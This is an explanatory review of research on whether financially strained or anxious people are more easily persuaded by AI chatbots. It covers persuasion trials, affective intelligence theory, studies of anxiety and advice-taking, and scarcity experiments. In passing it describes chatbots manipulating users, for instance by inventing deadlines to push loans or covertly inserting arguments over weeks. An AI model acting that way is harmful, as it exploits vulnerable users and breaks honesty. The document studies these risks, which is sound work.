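# Are economically threatened or anxious people more susceptible to AI persuasion?

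## What the question asks and how susceptibility is measured

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to change what people believe or do. It can work well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly against people's opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side. That is an average across registered voters from three US states, and it can hide large differences between people. The question is whether people who are short of money, afraid of losing it, or anxious are easier to persuade than others, or are harmed more when they are persuaded.

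Hardly any experiments have recorded participants' money troubles or anxiety and then checked whether an AI system persuaded participants with those problems more than others. Most of the relevant evidence covers only half of the question. Psychologists and political scientists have studied anxiety and hardship without AI, and AI researchers have run large persuasion trials on the general public.

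### Strain, threat and two kinds of anxiety

In everyday talk, the words "vulnerable" and "anxious" cover four different conditions. Economic strain is a present shortage of money, such as unpaid bills, debt or lost income. Economic threat is the prospect of economic loss, such as losing a job, whether or not the loss happens. State anxiety is anxiety felt at the moment, which an experiment can raise or lower. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel anxious, close to the personality trait psychologists call neuroticism.

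A person can have any one of these without the others. A calm trainee doctor who has a secure job but is two months behind on rent is under economic strain only. An engineer with ample savings who hears that the plant may close next year, but isn't worried, faces economic threat only. A normally calm, well-off person waiting for a biopsy result has high state anxiety. A civil servant with a guaranteed pension who has always worried easily, but is relaxed right now, has high trait anxiety and low state anxiety.

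An experiment by Sears (1967), *Social Anxiety, Opinion Structure, and Opinion Change*, suggests that the difference between state and trait anxiety matters for persuasion. Yale students completed a questionnaire on their lasting social anxiety and gave their views on the future of the American economy. About three weeks later, each read an essay arguing the opposite view, supposedly by a fellow student. Students who expected to discuss the economy with the essay's supposed writer, and had read a personality sketch describing that person as harshly critical, moved 4.41 points toward the essay on a scale with a 12-point range. Those who expected a gentler partner moved 2.74 points, and those who expected no discussion moved 2.63. The questionnaire scores did not predict who moved. The groups were small (29, 19 and 19 students), and the experiment tested fear of a classmate's scorn, which may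 work quite differently from fear of eviction.

### Persuasion, manipulation and discernment

Persuasion is any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example through deception or pressure. A chatbot persuades without manipulating when it sets out the full cost of a payday loan and recommends a cheaper lender, but it manipulates if it invents a deadline to hurry the borrower into signing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), makes much the same distinction. In its account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny.

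Susceptibility is how far a person's belief or behaviour moves in response to a given persuasive message. It is defined for a given message because the same person may yield to one argument and ignore another. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's output, but that the effect of those arguments depends on who the user is and what the user already thought. Measuring that effect takes experiments with people.

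Being easily persuaded is not a weakness when the argument is good. *Just the Facts* (2026) used conversations with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and participants who gave up a false belief did well to change their minds. Susceptibility is worrying when bad arguments move a person just as far as good ones. Discernment measures how much more a person is moved by accurate, sound arguments than by false or weak ones. Someone who moves 10 points for a sound argument and 2 for a false one has a discernment of 8 points. A gullible person who moves 10 points for both scores zero, as does an immovable person who moves for neither. A study that tested only sound arguments could not tell the gullible person from the discerning one, because both would move 10 points.

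### How a persuasion trial works

In a randomised persuasion trial, researchers first ask participants what they believe about a topic, often on a scale from 0 to 100 or from 1 to 5. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a persuasive conversation or to a placebo, which takes about as long but is unrelated to the topic. Velez and colleagues, for example, had their placebo group chat about autumn. Afterwards, everyone answers the original question again. The effect of persuasion is the change in the persuasion group minus the change in the placebo group. Researchers subtract the placebo group's change because answers change even without persuasion, as people reconsider or answer less carefully the second time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation.

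Researchers vary this plan, and the variations change what a result means. In the studies behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), every participant talked with a persuasive chatbot for at least three exchanges, and a randomly chosen group saw a warning first, so the studies measured the effect of the warning. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that also favoured one side, so their comparison isolates what conversation adds to one-sided reading. Some trials question participants again later to see whether the effect lasts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with a placebo video, the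 chatbot raised support for this kind of aid by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained five weeks later.

One study uses a five-point scale and another a hundred-point scale, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and an effect in SD is the change divided by that spread. The open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 points on the five-point scale, so one standard deviation was about 1.4 points. On a hundred-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the same effect would be 9 points.

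Dividing each group's shift by that group's own standard deviation can make two groups look differently susceptible when they moved by the same amount. Suppose a message moves anxious and calm people by 5 points each, but the standard deviation of answers is 25 among anxious people and 20 among calm people. The shifts are then 0.20 SD for the anxious and 0.25 SD for the calm. Dividing both shifts by the same number avoids this problem.

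A moderator is a characteristic of people or settings that makes a treatment effect larger or smaller. Prior opinion was a moderator in the basic income trial, where the open conversation moved initial supporters by 0.42 SD and initial opponents by 0.22 SD. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data. Whether anxious or hard-pressed people are more susceptible is also a question about moderators, and it is harder to answer than whether AI persuades at all. Researchers have to measure the characteristic before the conversation, since the conversation can make people anxious. They also need far more participants to detect a difference between two effects than to detect one effect. And they randomly assign the conversation but not debt or anxiety, so people in debt may also be younger, less educated or more trusting of chatbots, and any of these could be the reason they move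 more.

*Just the Facts* checked for this problem and found only weak correlations between trust in generative AI and the other characteristics it measured (at most 0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a link between trust and persuasion probably did not come from one of those characteristics. Money trouble and anxiety are probably more strongly correlated with each other, which would make their effects harder to separate. Sears avoided this difficulty for state anxiety by raising it experimentally, but it would be unethical to put people in debt for a study.

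### Different opinions, equal movement

Anxious people may hold different opinions from calm people without being easier to persuade. The invented numbers below show average support, from 0 to 100, for a government job guarantee.

| Group | Conversation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Persuasive | 62 | 71 | +9 |
| Anxious | Placebo | 62 | 63 | +1 |
| Calm | Persuasive | 45 | 54 | +9 |
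| Calm | Placebo | 45 | 46 | +1 |

Persuasion has an effect of 8 points in both groups (9 minus 1). Anxious people score 17 points higher both before and after. A researcher who surveyed only people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot, and only afterwards, would find scores of 71 for anxious people and 54 for the others, and might well wrongly attribute the existing gap to the chatbot.

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many randomised experiments, most of them with ordinary political messages, that groups which disagree sharply still move in the same direction and by about the same amount when they see the same information. This makes equal susceptibility a sensible starting assumption, but Coppock grants that the claim is far too broad if it covers everyone and every message, and his example groups are defined by party, prior opinion or age, not by economic threat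 or anxiety. Survey scales can also make a group look more or less susceptible than it is. For example, a group that starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however persuadable its members are.

### Exposure, effect and harm

Equal susceptibility does not mean equal risk. Risk can concentrate in a group because persuasive AI content reaches its members more often, because each conversation moves them further, or because each change of mind costs them more. In symbols:

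group risk = exposure × effect × harm

Two groups can be equally susceptible to AI persuasion but lose different amounts of money from it. For example, a chatbot might recommend a bad loan that costs the borrower $500, and people might take the loan in 2 of every 100 such conversations, whether they are financially comfortable or behind on their bills. If comfortable people have 5 of these conversations a year and people behind on their bills have 10, because they ask about borrowing more often, the expected yearly loss is 5 × 0.02 × $500 = $50 for a comfortable person and 10 × 0.02 × $500 = $100 for a person behind on bills. The second group's expected loss would also be twice as large if both groups had the same number of conversations but late fees raised the cost of the loan to $1,000 for people behind on their bills.

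Differences in exposure are easy to mistake for differences in susceptibility. In another arm of the basic income trial, participants spent eight weeks using an assistant that slipped in arguments against their views whenever the subject came up naturally. Those who had initially opposed basic income moved more than those who had supported it (0.057 SD versus 0.022 SD), the reverse of the result in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a likely reason is delivery, since arguments for basic income were easier to work in than arguments against it. The assistant raised the policy in an average of 3.0 conversations when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against it. Four in ten users of this assistant never encountered the subject.

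Exposure may well be the factor that varies most. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The essay compares pieces of content. Testing whether exposure also differs more than susceptibility between rich and poor people, or between anxious and calm people, would require separate data.

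Because the formula multiplies averages, it understates the risk when the people who meet the most persuasion are also the easiest to persuade. Suppose half the people in a group each have 18 conversations a year and change their minds in 3% of them, while the other half each have 2 and change their minds in 1%. The averages, 10 conversations and 2%, predict 0.20 changes of mind per person, but the true figure is 0.28. The harm term can also be negative, as when a chatbot talks someone out of a scam. Finally, the formula counts only harm from outcomes, while Akbulut and colleagues also count harm from the process, because they think an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs that person even when it fails.

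### Receiving a message and accepting it

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, argued in the 1960s that a message changes a person's mind only if the person first takes it in and then yields to it. The political scientist John Zaller built a similar sequence into his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, and Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, lists McGuire's work among its sources. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Zaller's two main assumptions. The first is that people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to meet and understand messages about it, which he calls receiving them. The second is that people tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only as far as they know enough to notice the clash. The chance that a message changes a mind is then the chance of receiving it multiplied by the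 chance of accepting it once received.

A condition that makes people pay more attention and resist less would raise both the chance that they receive a message and the chance that they accept it, so they would be persuaded more often. Affective intelligence theory predicts roughly this effect for anxiety. But if a condition raises one chance and lowers the other, the two effects can nearly cancel, even when people handle messages quite differently. For example, a calm person might receive 50% of messages and accept 40% of those, for a 20% chance of being persuaded. An anxious person who is more alert but also warier might receive 70% and accept 30%, for a 21% chance. Someone too distracted by unpaid bills to follow an argument closely, but with little energy to dispute it, might receive 30% and accept 60%, for an 18% chance.

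McGuire also predicted from this that people with a moderate amount of such a trait may be the easiest to persuade. Let *a* stand for anxiety on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the chance of receiving a message is 1 − *a* and the chance of accepting it once received is *a*. The chance of being persuaded is the product of the two, which is 0.09 when *a* is 0.1, 0.25 when *a* is 0.5, and 0.09 again when *a* is 0.9. Researchers comparing mild with moderate anxiety would then conclude that anxiety makes people easier to persuade, and those comparing moderate with severe anxiety would conclude the opposite. Sears cited McGuire in a similar warning about his own result, saying that stronger fear than he had aroused might have made people stubborn or blocked their attention.

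Zaller has since said that his model fits some opinions better than others. It describes how people pick up positions from political leaders, but leaves out views that leaders cannot easily shape, including the judgements many voters make based on their own finances. Those opinions may matter most for people in economic trouble.

The two steps also affect how to interpret the AI trials. As Chen and colleagues point out, most studies measure persuasion only among people already exposed to the message. Participants have agreed to hold the conversation, usually for pay, so they give it attention that they might not give it in ordinary life. If the calm person and the distracted debtor from the example above joined such a trial and both received 90% of what the chatbot told them, the calm person's chance of changing their mind would be 36% and the debtor's 54%. The debtor would be 50% more likely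 to be persuaded in the trial, despite being slightly harder to persuade than the calm person outside it.

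## How anxiety changes the way people handle political information

Affective intelligence theory is the best-known reason for expecting anxious people to be easier to persuade about politics. The political scientists Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen set it out in their 2000 book *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment*. They argued that people mostly vote out of habit and that anxiety makes them stop and think. Many scholars had assumed instead that emotion competes with reason, so that a frightened voter judges worse than a calm one.

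### Habit, surveillance and interruption

According to affective intelligence theory, the brain assesses a situation before the person is aware of it, and emotions have much of their effect during that delay. *How Affective Intelligence Theory Can Help Us Understand Politics* (Marcus, 2017) cites experiments in which awareness lagged about half a second behind the senses.

A habit system, which the 2000 book calls the disposition system, runs familiar routines. Driving takes little conscious control, and Marcus thinks the same is true of voting. A lifelong Republican, for example, finds the Republican on the ballot and ticks the box. Enthusiasm rises when a routine is working and falls when it isn't. The paper *The Weight of Passion* points out that the book is unclear on whether enthusiasm only strengthens a habit that has just succeeded or can also trigger a habit in a new situation. If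 enthusiasm can trigger habits, a cheerful message may send people back to their old loyalties before they have thought about it.

A surveillance system meanwhile scans for anything new or threatening. While it finds nothing, the person feels calm and carries on. When it finds something, the theory describes this sequence:

1. Anxiety rises.
2. The person stops acting on habit, and existing convictions count for less.
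3. The person pays more attention and looks for information about the threat.
4. The person decides on the basis of what they have learned, and goes back to habit when the situation feels familiar again.

Suppose a lifelong Republican reads that the factory where she works may close. Last month she would have skipped an article about the Democrats' plan for local industry. Now she reads it and compares the plan with the Republican one. She may still vote Republican, but she will base her vote on the plans rather than the party label. In the two-step account of persuasion, she has become more likely both to receive a message from the other side and to accept it.

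The theory is about state anxiety triggered by something new. It fits economic threat, such as news of layoffs, better than long-standing economic strain, because a person who has been behind on rent for three years is in a painful but familiar situation. (Research on scarcity separately examines whether money trouble uses up attention.) The theory also explains less about trait anxiety, the lasting tendency to be anxious, although this tendency is associated with different opinions. PsyPost's *People with anxious tendencies are more likely to support left-wing economic policy* describes surveys in which the most anxious people scored 0.26 to 0.68 SD higher on support for such policies than the least anxious, about as strong a link as the one with income. But those surveys measured opinions, not susceptibility to persuasion.

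### What frightened people read and whom they trust

Ted Brader, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested the theory with campaign advertisements. He recruited 286 people in Massachusetts during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor and showed them a news broadcast with a campaign ad in the break. The ad had either an upbeat or a critical script. Each script came in a plain version and a version with emotional music and pictures, which were uplifting for the upbeat script and menacing for the critical one. Both versions of a script used the same words, so any difference in their effects came from the emotional cues. Uplifting cues made people keener to vote and more attached to the candidate they already preferred. Menacing cues made people rely less on their earlier preferences and moved them towards the ad's sponsor.

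Both results fit the theory, but Brader's frightening material was part of the message. His experiment shows that a frightening ad can persuade better than a plain one with the same words. It doesn't show that people who are already frightened, perhaps about rent, are more easily persuaded by an ordinary message on another subject, and the AI question is mostly about such people.

In some of the studies behind their 2015 book *Anxious Politics*, Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian induced anxiety separately from the political message. In one, they asked some participants to write down what worried them about immigration and others to write down their thoughts about it. Participants could then browse a mock news site with both threatening and unthreatening stories. The worried group did look for information, as the theory predicts, but favoured the threatening stories and was more likely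 to remember and agree with them. Careful deliberation would have meant reading both kinds. They add in the book that partisanship affects who remembers the threatening news.

Anxiety also affected whom people trusted. When the threat was a disease, such as swine flu or an invented smallpox outbreak, anxiety increased trust in people with relevant expertise. On issues that divide the parties, anxious people put more trust in whichever party had the better reputation for handling the problem. They were also drawn to policies that promised protection from the threat. The book's closing chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, concludes that anxiety can strengthen or damage democracy, depending on how leaders use it. The topics studied were immigration, terrorism, disease and climate change, so the findings apply to economic threat only by analogy.

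PoliSciData, a website that summarises political science research, describes a study of the COVID-19 pandemic. In survey experiments, people whose anxiety centred on economic disruption were more likely to prefer parties that opposed strict lockdowns. In Madrid's 2021 regional election, areas with more economic damage shifted towards anti-lockdown parties, while areas with more illness shifted towards pro-lockdown ones. So two equally anxious people can be open to opposite arguments, depending on what they fear.

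Nicholas Valentino and colleagues tested whether worry helps people learn. In *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* (2008), they provoked different emotions about an election and then let participants look up the candidates online. Anxious participants searched more and learned more, while anger had no such benefit. A 2009 follow-up found that anxiety made people more willing to read material that challenged their own side, but only when they expected the information to be useful later. In ordinary life, anxious people may not have that expectation.

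Gadarian says in Syracuse University's *Does Fear and Anxiety Get People to the Polls?* (2024) that very high anxiety can also lead to avoidance, and that people act more readily when someone pairs the worry with a way to resolve it. Milder worry seems to encourage political participation. Phillips and Plutzer, in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, matched survey answers to official voting records and found that worry raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections. It is uncertain how far these findings generalise, because research on anxiety and politics has covered only a few sources of anxiety and a few phases of the election cycle, as Pyle complained in *Anxiety, Political Attitudes, and Voting Behavior* (2012).

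### The Ladd and Lenz dispute

Much of the original evidence for the theory came from election surveys that asked people whether a candidate had ever made them feel afraid. Party loyalty predicted the vote less well among people who said their own party's candidate had made them afraid. Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen concluded that anxiety had interrupted their habit of voting for the party.

Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz reanalysed this evidence in a 2008 paper, *Reassessing the Role of Anxiety in Vote Choice*, and argued that simpler explanations fit it better. Fear of a candidate may make people like the candidate less without changing how they think, or people who already dislike a candidate may say that the candidate frightens them.

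Reverse causation could produce the same pattern, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that out of 100 Democrats, 20 dislike their party's nominee and will vote for someone else, while the other 80 will vote for the nominee. In a survey, 15 of the 20 say the nominee frightens them, and so do 8 of the 80. Of the 23 people who report fear, only 8 (35%) vote for their party, compared with 72 (94%) of the 77 who report none. Anxiety changed no one's vote in this example, yet it seems to have made people less likely to vote out of party habit. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* lists another possibility, raised by other scholars in 2012, that the survey question may actually measure mixed feelings about one's own party.

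Marcus, MacKuen and Neuman replied in *Parsimony and Complexity* (2011), defending the more complicated account in which anxiety changes how people decide. Brader sided with them in *The Political Relevance of Emotions* (2011). He wrote that Ladd and Lenz had viewed both the theory and the evidence too narrowly, and that their reanalysis, even if accepted, did not provide enough evidence for their conclusions.

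Experiments can settle part of this, because when researchers decide at random who becomes anxious, existing opinions can't be the cause of the anxiety. Brader's ad experiments used random assignment, but they don't show whether the menacing pictures made people think or only made them dislike the sponsor's opponent. A cleaner method is to create incidental anxiety, which comes from something unrelated to the decision, such as a frightening film. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* uses this method to test the rival explanations.

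The survey evidence alone therefore only weakly supports the claim that anxiety loosens party loyalty. The experiments better support the narrower claim that anxiety leads people to look for information. Affective Intelligence Theory is still debated. Marcus (2023), in *Evaluating the status of theories of emotion in political science and psychology*, reviewed it alongside competing theories, and a reply by the psychologist Ira Roseman, *An Emotion System Theory to address gaps in Affective Intelligence Theory* (2025), proposes a broader replacement.

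### Anxiety and advice

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) tested whether anxious people can tell good advice from bad. None of the studies above directly tested this for political arguments. Across eight experiments, the paper reported that anxious people sought more advice, followed it more closely and failed to distinguish good advice from bad. If that is right, anxiety makes people seriously vulnerable to bad advice. But nobody can currently check the results, because the data are missing.

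*Worry at Work* (Brooks, 2013), a dissertation that includes the paper, describes the first experiment, in which 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. Half then watched a film clip of a mountain-climbing accident, and half watched a documentary about fish. Everyone could then ask for another person's guesses before guessing again. In the anxious group 90% asked, compared with 72% in the neutral group.

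The researchers measured how closely people followed advice with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses $10, hears $20 and settles on $14 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. Among the students who asked for advice, the average weight was 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the neutral group. In a later experiment, 122 people guessed the value of coins in a jar after writing about either an anxious memory or their usual evenings, and the weights were 0.61 and 0.36 respectively. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, in which people typically moved 32% of the way towards an adviser who seemed poor, 37% towards one described neutrally, and 48% towards one who seemed good. The neutral groups were therefore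 close to the typical result for a neutrally described adviser, while the anxious groups gave unremarkable strangers more weight than people usually give good advisers.

In the weight-guessing experiment, the advice was within 5% of the true weight, so students who followed it would usually have improved their guesses. The later experiments varied the advice or the adviser to test whether people could tell better from worse. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the better advice or adviser.

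| What varied | Measure | Neutral group | Anxious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was reasonable, or far too high | Rated quality, 1 to 7 | 5.44 and 3.86 | 5.56 and 5.29 |
| Adviser had been right 80% of the time, or 50% | Weight of advice | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.56 and 0.60 |
| Adviser earned money for accuracy, or for pushing guesses too high | Weight of advice | 0.34 and 0.15 | 0.58 and 0.61 |

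The neutral groups distinguished better advice or advisers from worse ones in all three comparisons, while the anxious groups hardly did, even when they knew that the adviser profited from misleading them. The difference between the groups was clear in the first two comparisons but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the third, which concerned payment. The first comparison varied the advice itself. The other two gave everyone the same advice and varied only the description of the adviser, so they tested whether people notice warning signs about a source.

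The proposed explanation is low self-confidence. Anxious participants reported less confidence in their own judgement, and the less confident they were, the more they followed the advice. They were also slower on an attention test that asks people to name the colour of a word's lettering while ignoring the word, but slowness did not predict who followed advice. The confidence results of one experiment are reported inconsistently. The text describes anxious participants as less confident, but their printed average is higher (3.62 against 3.00).

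The raw data could show which is right. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data for their joint papers came from, Brooks and Schweitzer both say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, including the one on advisers' payment. They do not know whether she was involved in the other three, and neither has the data to reproduce any of the results. The site does not vet their answers. In 2021 Gino was accused of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. The advice paper was not one of the four that Harvard investigated. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider one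 of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

The findings of the advice experiments should be treated as a hypothesis until other researchers test them. Sears's small experiment at Yale gives part of the hypothesis a little independent support, because students who expected a harsh discussion partner moved further towards an essay's position. But Sears did not compare good essays with bad ones, so the claim about discernment rests on the Gino paper alone. The tasks in the advice experiments were also very unlike political conversation. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, participants received all the advice second-hand and never met an adviser. They mostly saw a number, with no reasons to examine. Anxious people might judge advice better when an adviser has to give reasons, or they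 might judge it worse if the adviser is good at inventing them.

### Anger

Affective intelligence theory predicts that anger has nearly the opposite effect on persuasion from anxiety, although both are unpleasant. In Marcus's account, anger arises when someone breaks a familiar rule, and it triggers a habitual response, such as making a scornful remark or rallying to one's own side. Angry people already know who is at fault, so they don't look for information and rely more on their existing convictions, whereas anxious people rely on them less.

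Marcus, Valentino and the political scientists Pavlos Vasilopoulos and Martial Foucault compared the two emotions in France after the 2015 terrorist attacks. They found that anger was associated with more support for the far-right Front National and anxiety with less. This conflicts with the common view that fear drives people to authoritarian parties. But the study relied on self-reported emotions, so Ladd and Lenz's objection applies again. People who already leaned towards the Front National may have been more willing to call themselves angry.

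Experiments on advice had similar results, but they come from the same troubled source. In one of the Gino paper's eight experiments, 127 students watched a frightening, infuriating or neutral film clip. The anxious students followed advice more than the neutral group, and the angry students followed it less. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) had earlier reported that anger made people less receptive to advice and gratitude made them more receptive.

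The distinction between anxiety and anger matters for people in economic trouble because the same event can cause either emotion. A worker who hears rumours of layoffs may be anxious, while a colleague who has just lost her job and blames the management may be furious. If the theory is right, the anxious worker is easier to persuade than usual and the angry one is harder. A survey that measured only how "distressed" they felt would group them together, and their reactions could cancel out.

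### Predictions for a chatbot

A chatbot can answer every question, respond to each objection and keep going for as long as the user does. The large AI persuasion trials suggest that chatbots persuade partly through the amount of information they supply. None of the research on anxiety used a persuader like this, and the accounts predict different results. The invented numbers below show how many points people might move towards a chatbot's position.

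| Group | Sound argument | False argument | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm people | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Anxious people, if anxiety makes them think harder | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Anxious people, if anxiety makes them doubt their own judgement | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Anxious people, if anxiety makes no difference | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Affective intelligence theory favours the second row. On this theory, an anxious person wants information, which a chatbot can supply in quantity, and is less likely than usual to resist it out of party loyalty. Thinking harder should help the person catch false claims, though a chatbot that produces dozens of plausible ones could mislead even a careful reader. The advice experiments favour the third row. If Ladd and Lenz are right that the surveys never showed anxiety changing how people decide, we should expect the last row.

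Albertson and Gadarian's findings suggest that how easily a chatbot persuades anxious people also depends on what it argues. Someone afraid of losing a job may readily accept that the danger is real and that a particular policy would protect them, but be slow to accept that there is nothing to worry about. Trust matters too, since anxious people turned to experts in the disease studies and to parties on partisan issues. Anxiety might therefore help a chatbot persuade people who regard it as an expert, but it might not help if they regard it as a political opponent's tool.

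A patient chatbot might also change the user's anxiety. If it calms the user, the theory implies that they should return to their old habits, perhaps before the conversation ends, and they may end up no easier to persuade than anyone else. If it keeps describing new dangers, the user should stay alert and open to argument for longer, at least until they become frightened enough to leave the conversation.

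## How money worries affect judgement and political views

The scarcity hypothesis applies more directly than affective intelligence theory to people who have been short of money for years. According to the hypothesis, money worries occupy people's attention even when they are doing something else, leaving less of it for other reasoning. If so, someone behind on rent may follow a chatbot's argument less closely than a financially secure person would, and may also be slower to notice its flaws.

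The best-known tests of whether money worries impair thinking are in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, by Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013). The paper defines poverty as a gap between what a person needs and what they have, so the hypothesis applies to a newly unemployed manager as well as a farmer with little land. Because the hypothesis is about circumstances, it predicts that the same person will think less clearly when money is short and recover when it arrives.

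### Shoppers and farmers

Mani and colleagues first ran experiments with shoppers at a New Jersey mall. In one, 101 people read about four financial problems, such as a car that needed repairs, and considered how they would deal with each. A randomly chosen group got problems that were cheap to fix ($150 for the car), and the rest got expensive ones ($1,500). While still thinking about each problem, the shoppers took two tests. The first was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of IQ tests, in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern. The second measured cognitive control by having people press keys quickly, often against their first impulse.

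The researchers then split the shoppers into a richer and a poorer half. The two halves did about equally well after the cheap problems. After the expensive ones, the poorer half did much worse on both tests, while the richer half did as well as before. The effects were around 0.9 SD, which Mani and colleagues compare to losing a night's sleep or about 13 IQ points. Few of these shoppers were destitute, since the median household income was about $70,000 and the lowest about $20,000.

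Three more experiments tested simpler explanations. When the same large numbers appeared in problems unrelated to money, poorer shoppers did no worse than richer ones, so fear of arithmetic was not the cause. Paying shoppers 25 cents per correct answer did not close the gap, and the poorer half earned 18% less. The gap also remained when shoppers finished each financial problem before starting the tests.

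The second study followed 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who receive most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 99% had loans and 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 13% and 4% afterwards. The farmers solved 4.35 of 10 Raven's puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also took a number version of the Stroop test, in which the right response is the number of digits shown ("three" for "5 5 5"). They took 146 seconds and made 5.93 errors before the harvest, compared with 131 seconds and 5.16 errors after it.

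Sugar mills stagger the harvest, so in the same month some farmers had harvested and others had not. This let the researchers separate the effect of money from that of the season. The 316 farmers who had finished harvesting but were still waiting for payment at the first test showed the same pattern, so hard physical work or worry about the crop is an unlikely explanation. To check whether practice had raised the second scores, the researchers tested 100 other farmers only after the harvest. This group solved as many puzzles and was as fast on the Stroop test as the farmers taking the tests a second time, although practice may explain some of the fall in errors.

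Stress did not seem to explain the results. In a pilot study with 188 farmers, blood pressure was higher before the harvest, but adjusting for blood pressure and heart rate did not change the difference in Stroop errors. Economic strain may therefore impair thinking without making people anxious, though these are crude measures of anxiety.

### Before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect among 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less. They randomly assigned them to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the larger of their two studies, median spending over the past week was $400 for people surveyed before payday and $600 for those surveyed afterwards.

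That study used the farmers' Stroop test, and the two groups' speeds differed by 0.004 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 SD. The farmers were 1.12 SD slower before their harvest than after it. Carvalho and colleagues calculated that a harvest would have to change people's finances more than 20 times as much as a payday to reconcile the two results. They also found no difference in memory, resistance to intuitive but wrong answers, or the consistency of people's choices. The results were similar among people under the most strain, such as those who regularly ran out of money for food.

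People surveyed before payday did differ from the other group when choosing between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later: they were more drawn to money they could have immediately. But they were no more impatient when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one later, which suggests that they simply needed the cash. That is a good reason to want money now, but an observer could easily mistake it for poor judgement.

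Dykstra (2024), in *Patience Across Payday*, found that a shortage of money can make people more careful. She offered 1,229 people an arrangement that would bind them to the patient choice. They were 34% more likely to accept it eight days before payday than one day after.

The dispute continues, with Mani and colleagues arguing in a later paper, *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, that even small changes in cash can have large mental effects on people with low and irregular incomes, and that the mental load grows as payday approaches. Apart from the difference in the amount of money, harvest cleared almost all the farmers' debts, whereas a monthly pay cheque may leave a debtor owing nearly as much as before.

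### What survives

Many later experiments tried to produce a feeling of scarcity with a short task, such as writing about a time without enough money. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) reran 20 scarcity studies online, with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Only four produced statistically significant results. Sixteen of the 20 effects were smaller than in the original studies, and six went in the opposite direction.

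In a 2022 *Correction*, O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledged that two of the 20 original studies had found no effect. They also withdrew one of the unsuccessful replications, because its materials differed from the original's, and ran it again. Four leading scarcity researchers had accused them of mischaracterising the field. Correcting the analyses of those four researchers' studies barely changed the results.

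Three of the four successful replications had people think about lacking money and then make a financial or consumer decision. O'Donnell and colleagues concluded that feeling poor may affect such decisions, but that brief reminders of scarcity have little effect on cognitive ability. They did not rerun the study of the farmers, and imagining poverty for a few minutes may be very different from being in debt.

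Two large field studies have since varied when people received money. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) hired 408 low-income men in the Indian state of Odisha to make leaf plates for two weeks. The men were paid per plate, and 86% said they were worried about money. Some received all their pay at the end. The others received what they had earned so far four days before the end, and many used it to repay loans the same day.

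Starting the next day, the men who were paid early made 6.9% more plates (0.11 SD) than those still waiting. The effect was about twice as large among the poorer workers. Signs of inattention in the plates, such as holes where a worker had removed a misplaced stitch, fell by 0.08 SD overall, which could be chance. The fall was clearer among the poorer workers, at 0.13 SD. Higher pay per plate made the men work faster but did not reduce the signs of inattention, so the early pay probably improved their focus as well as their motivation.

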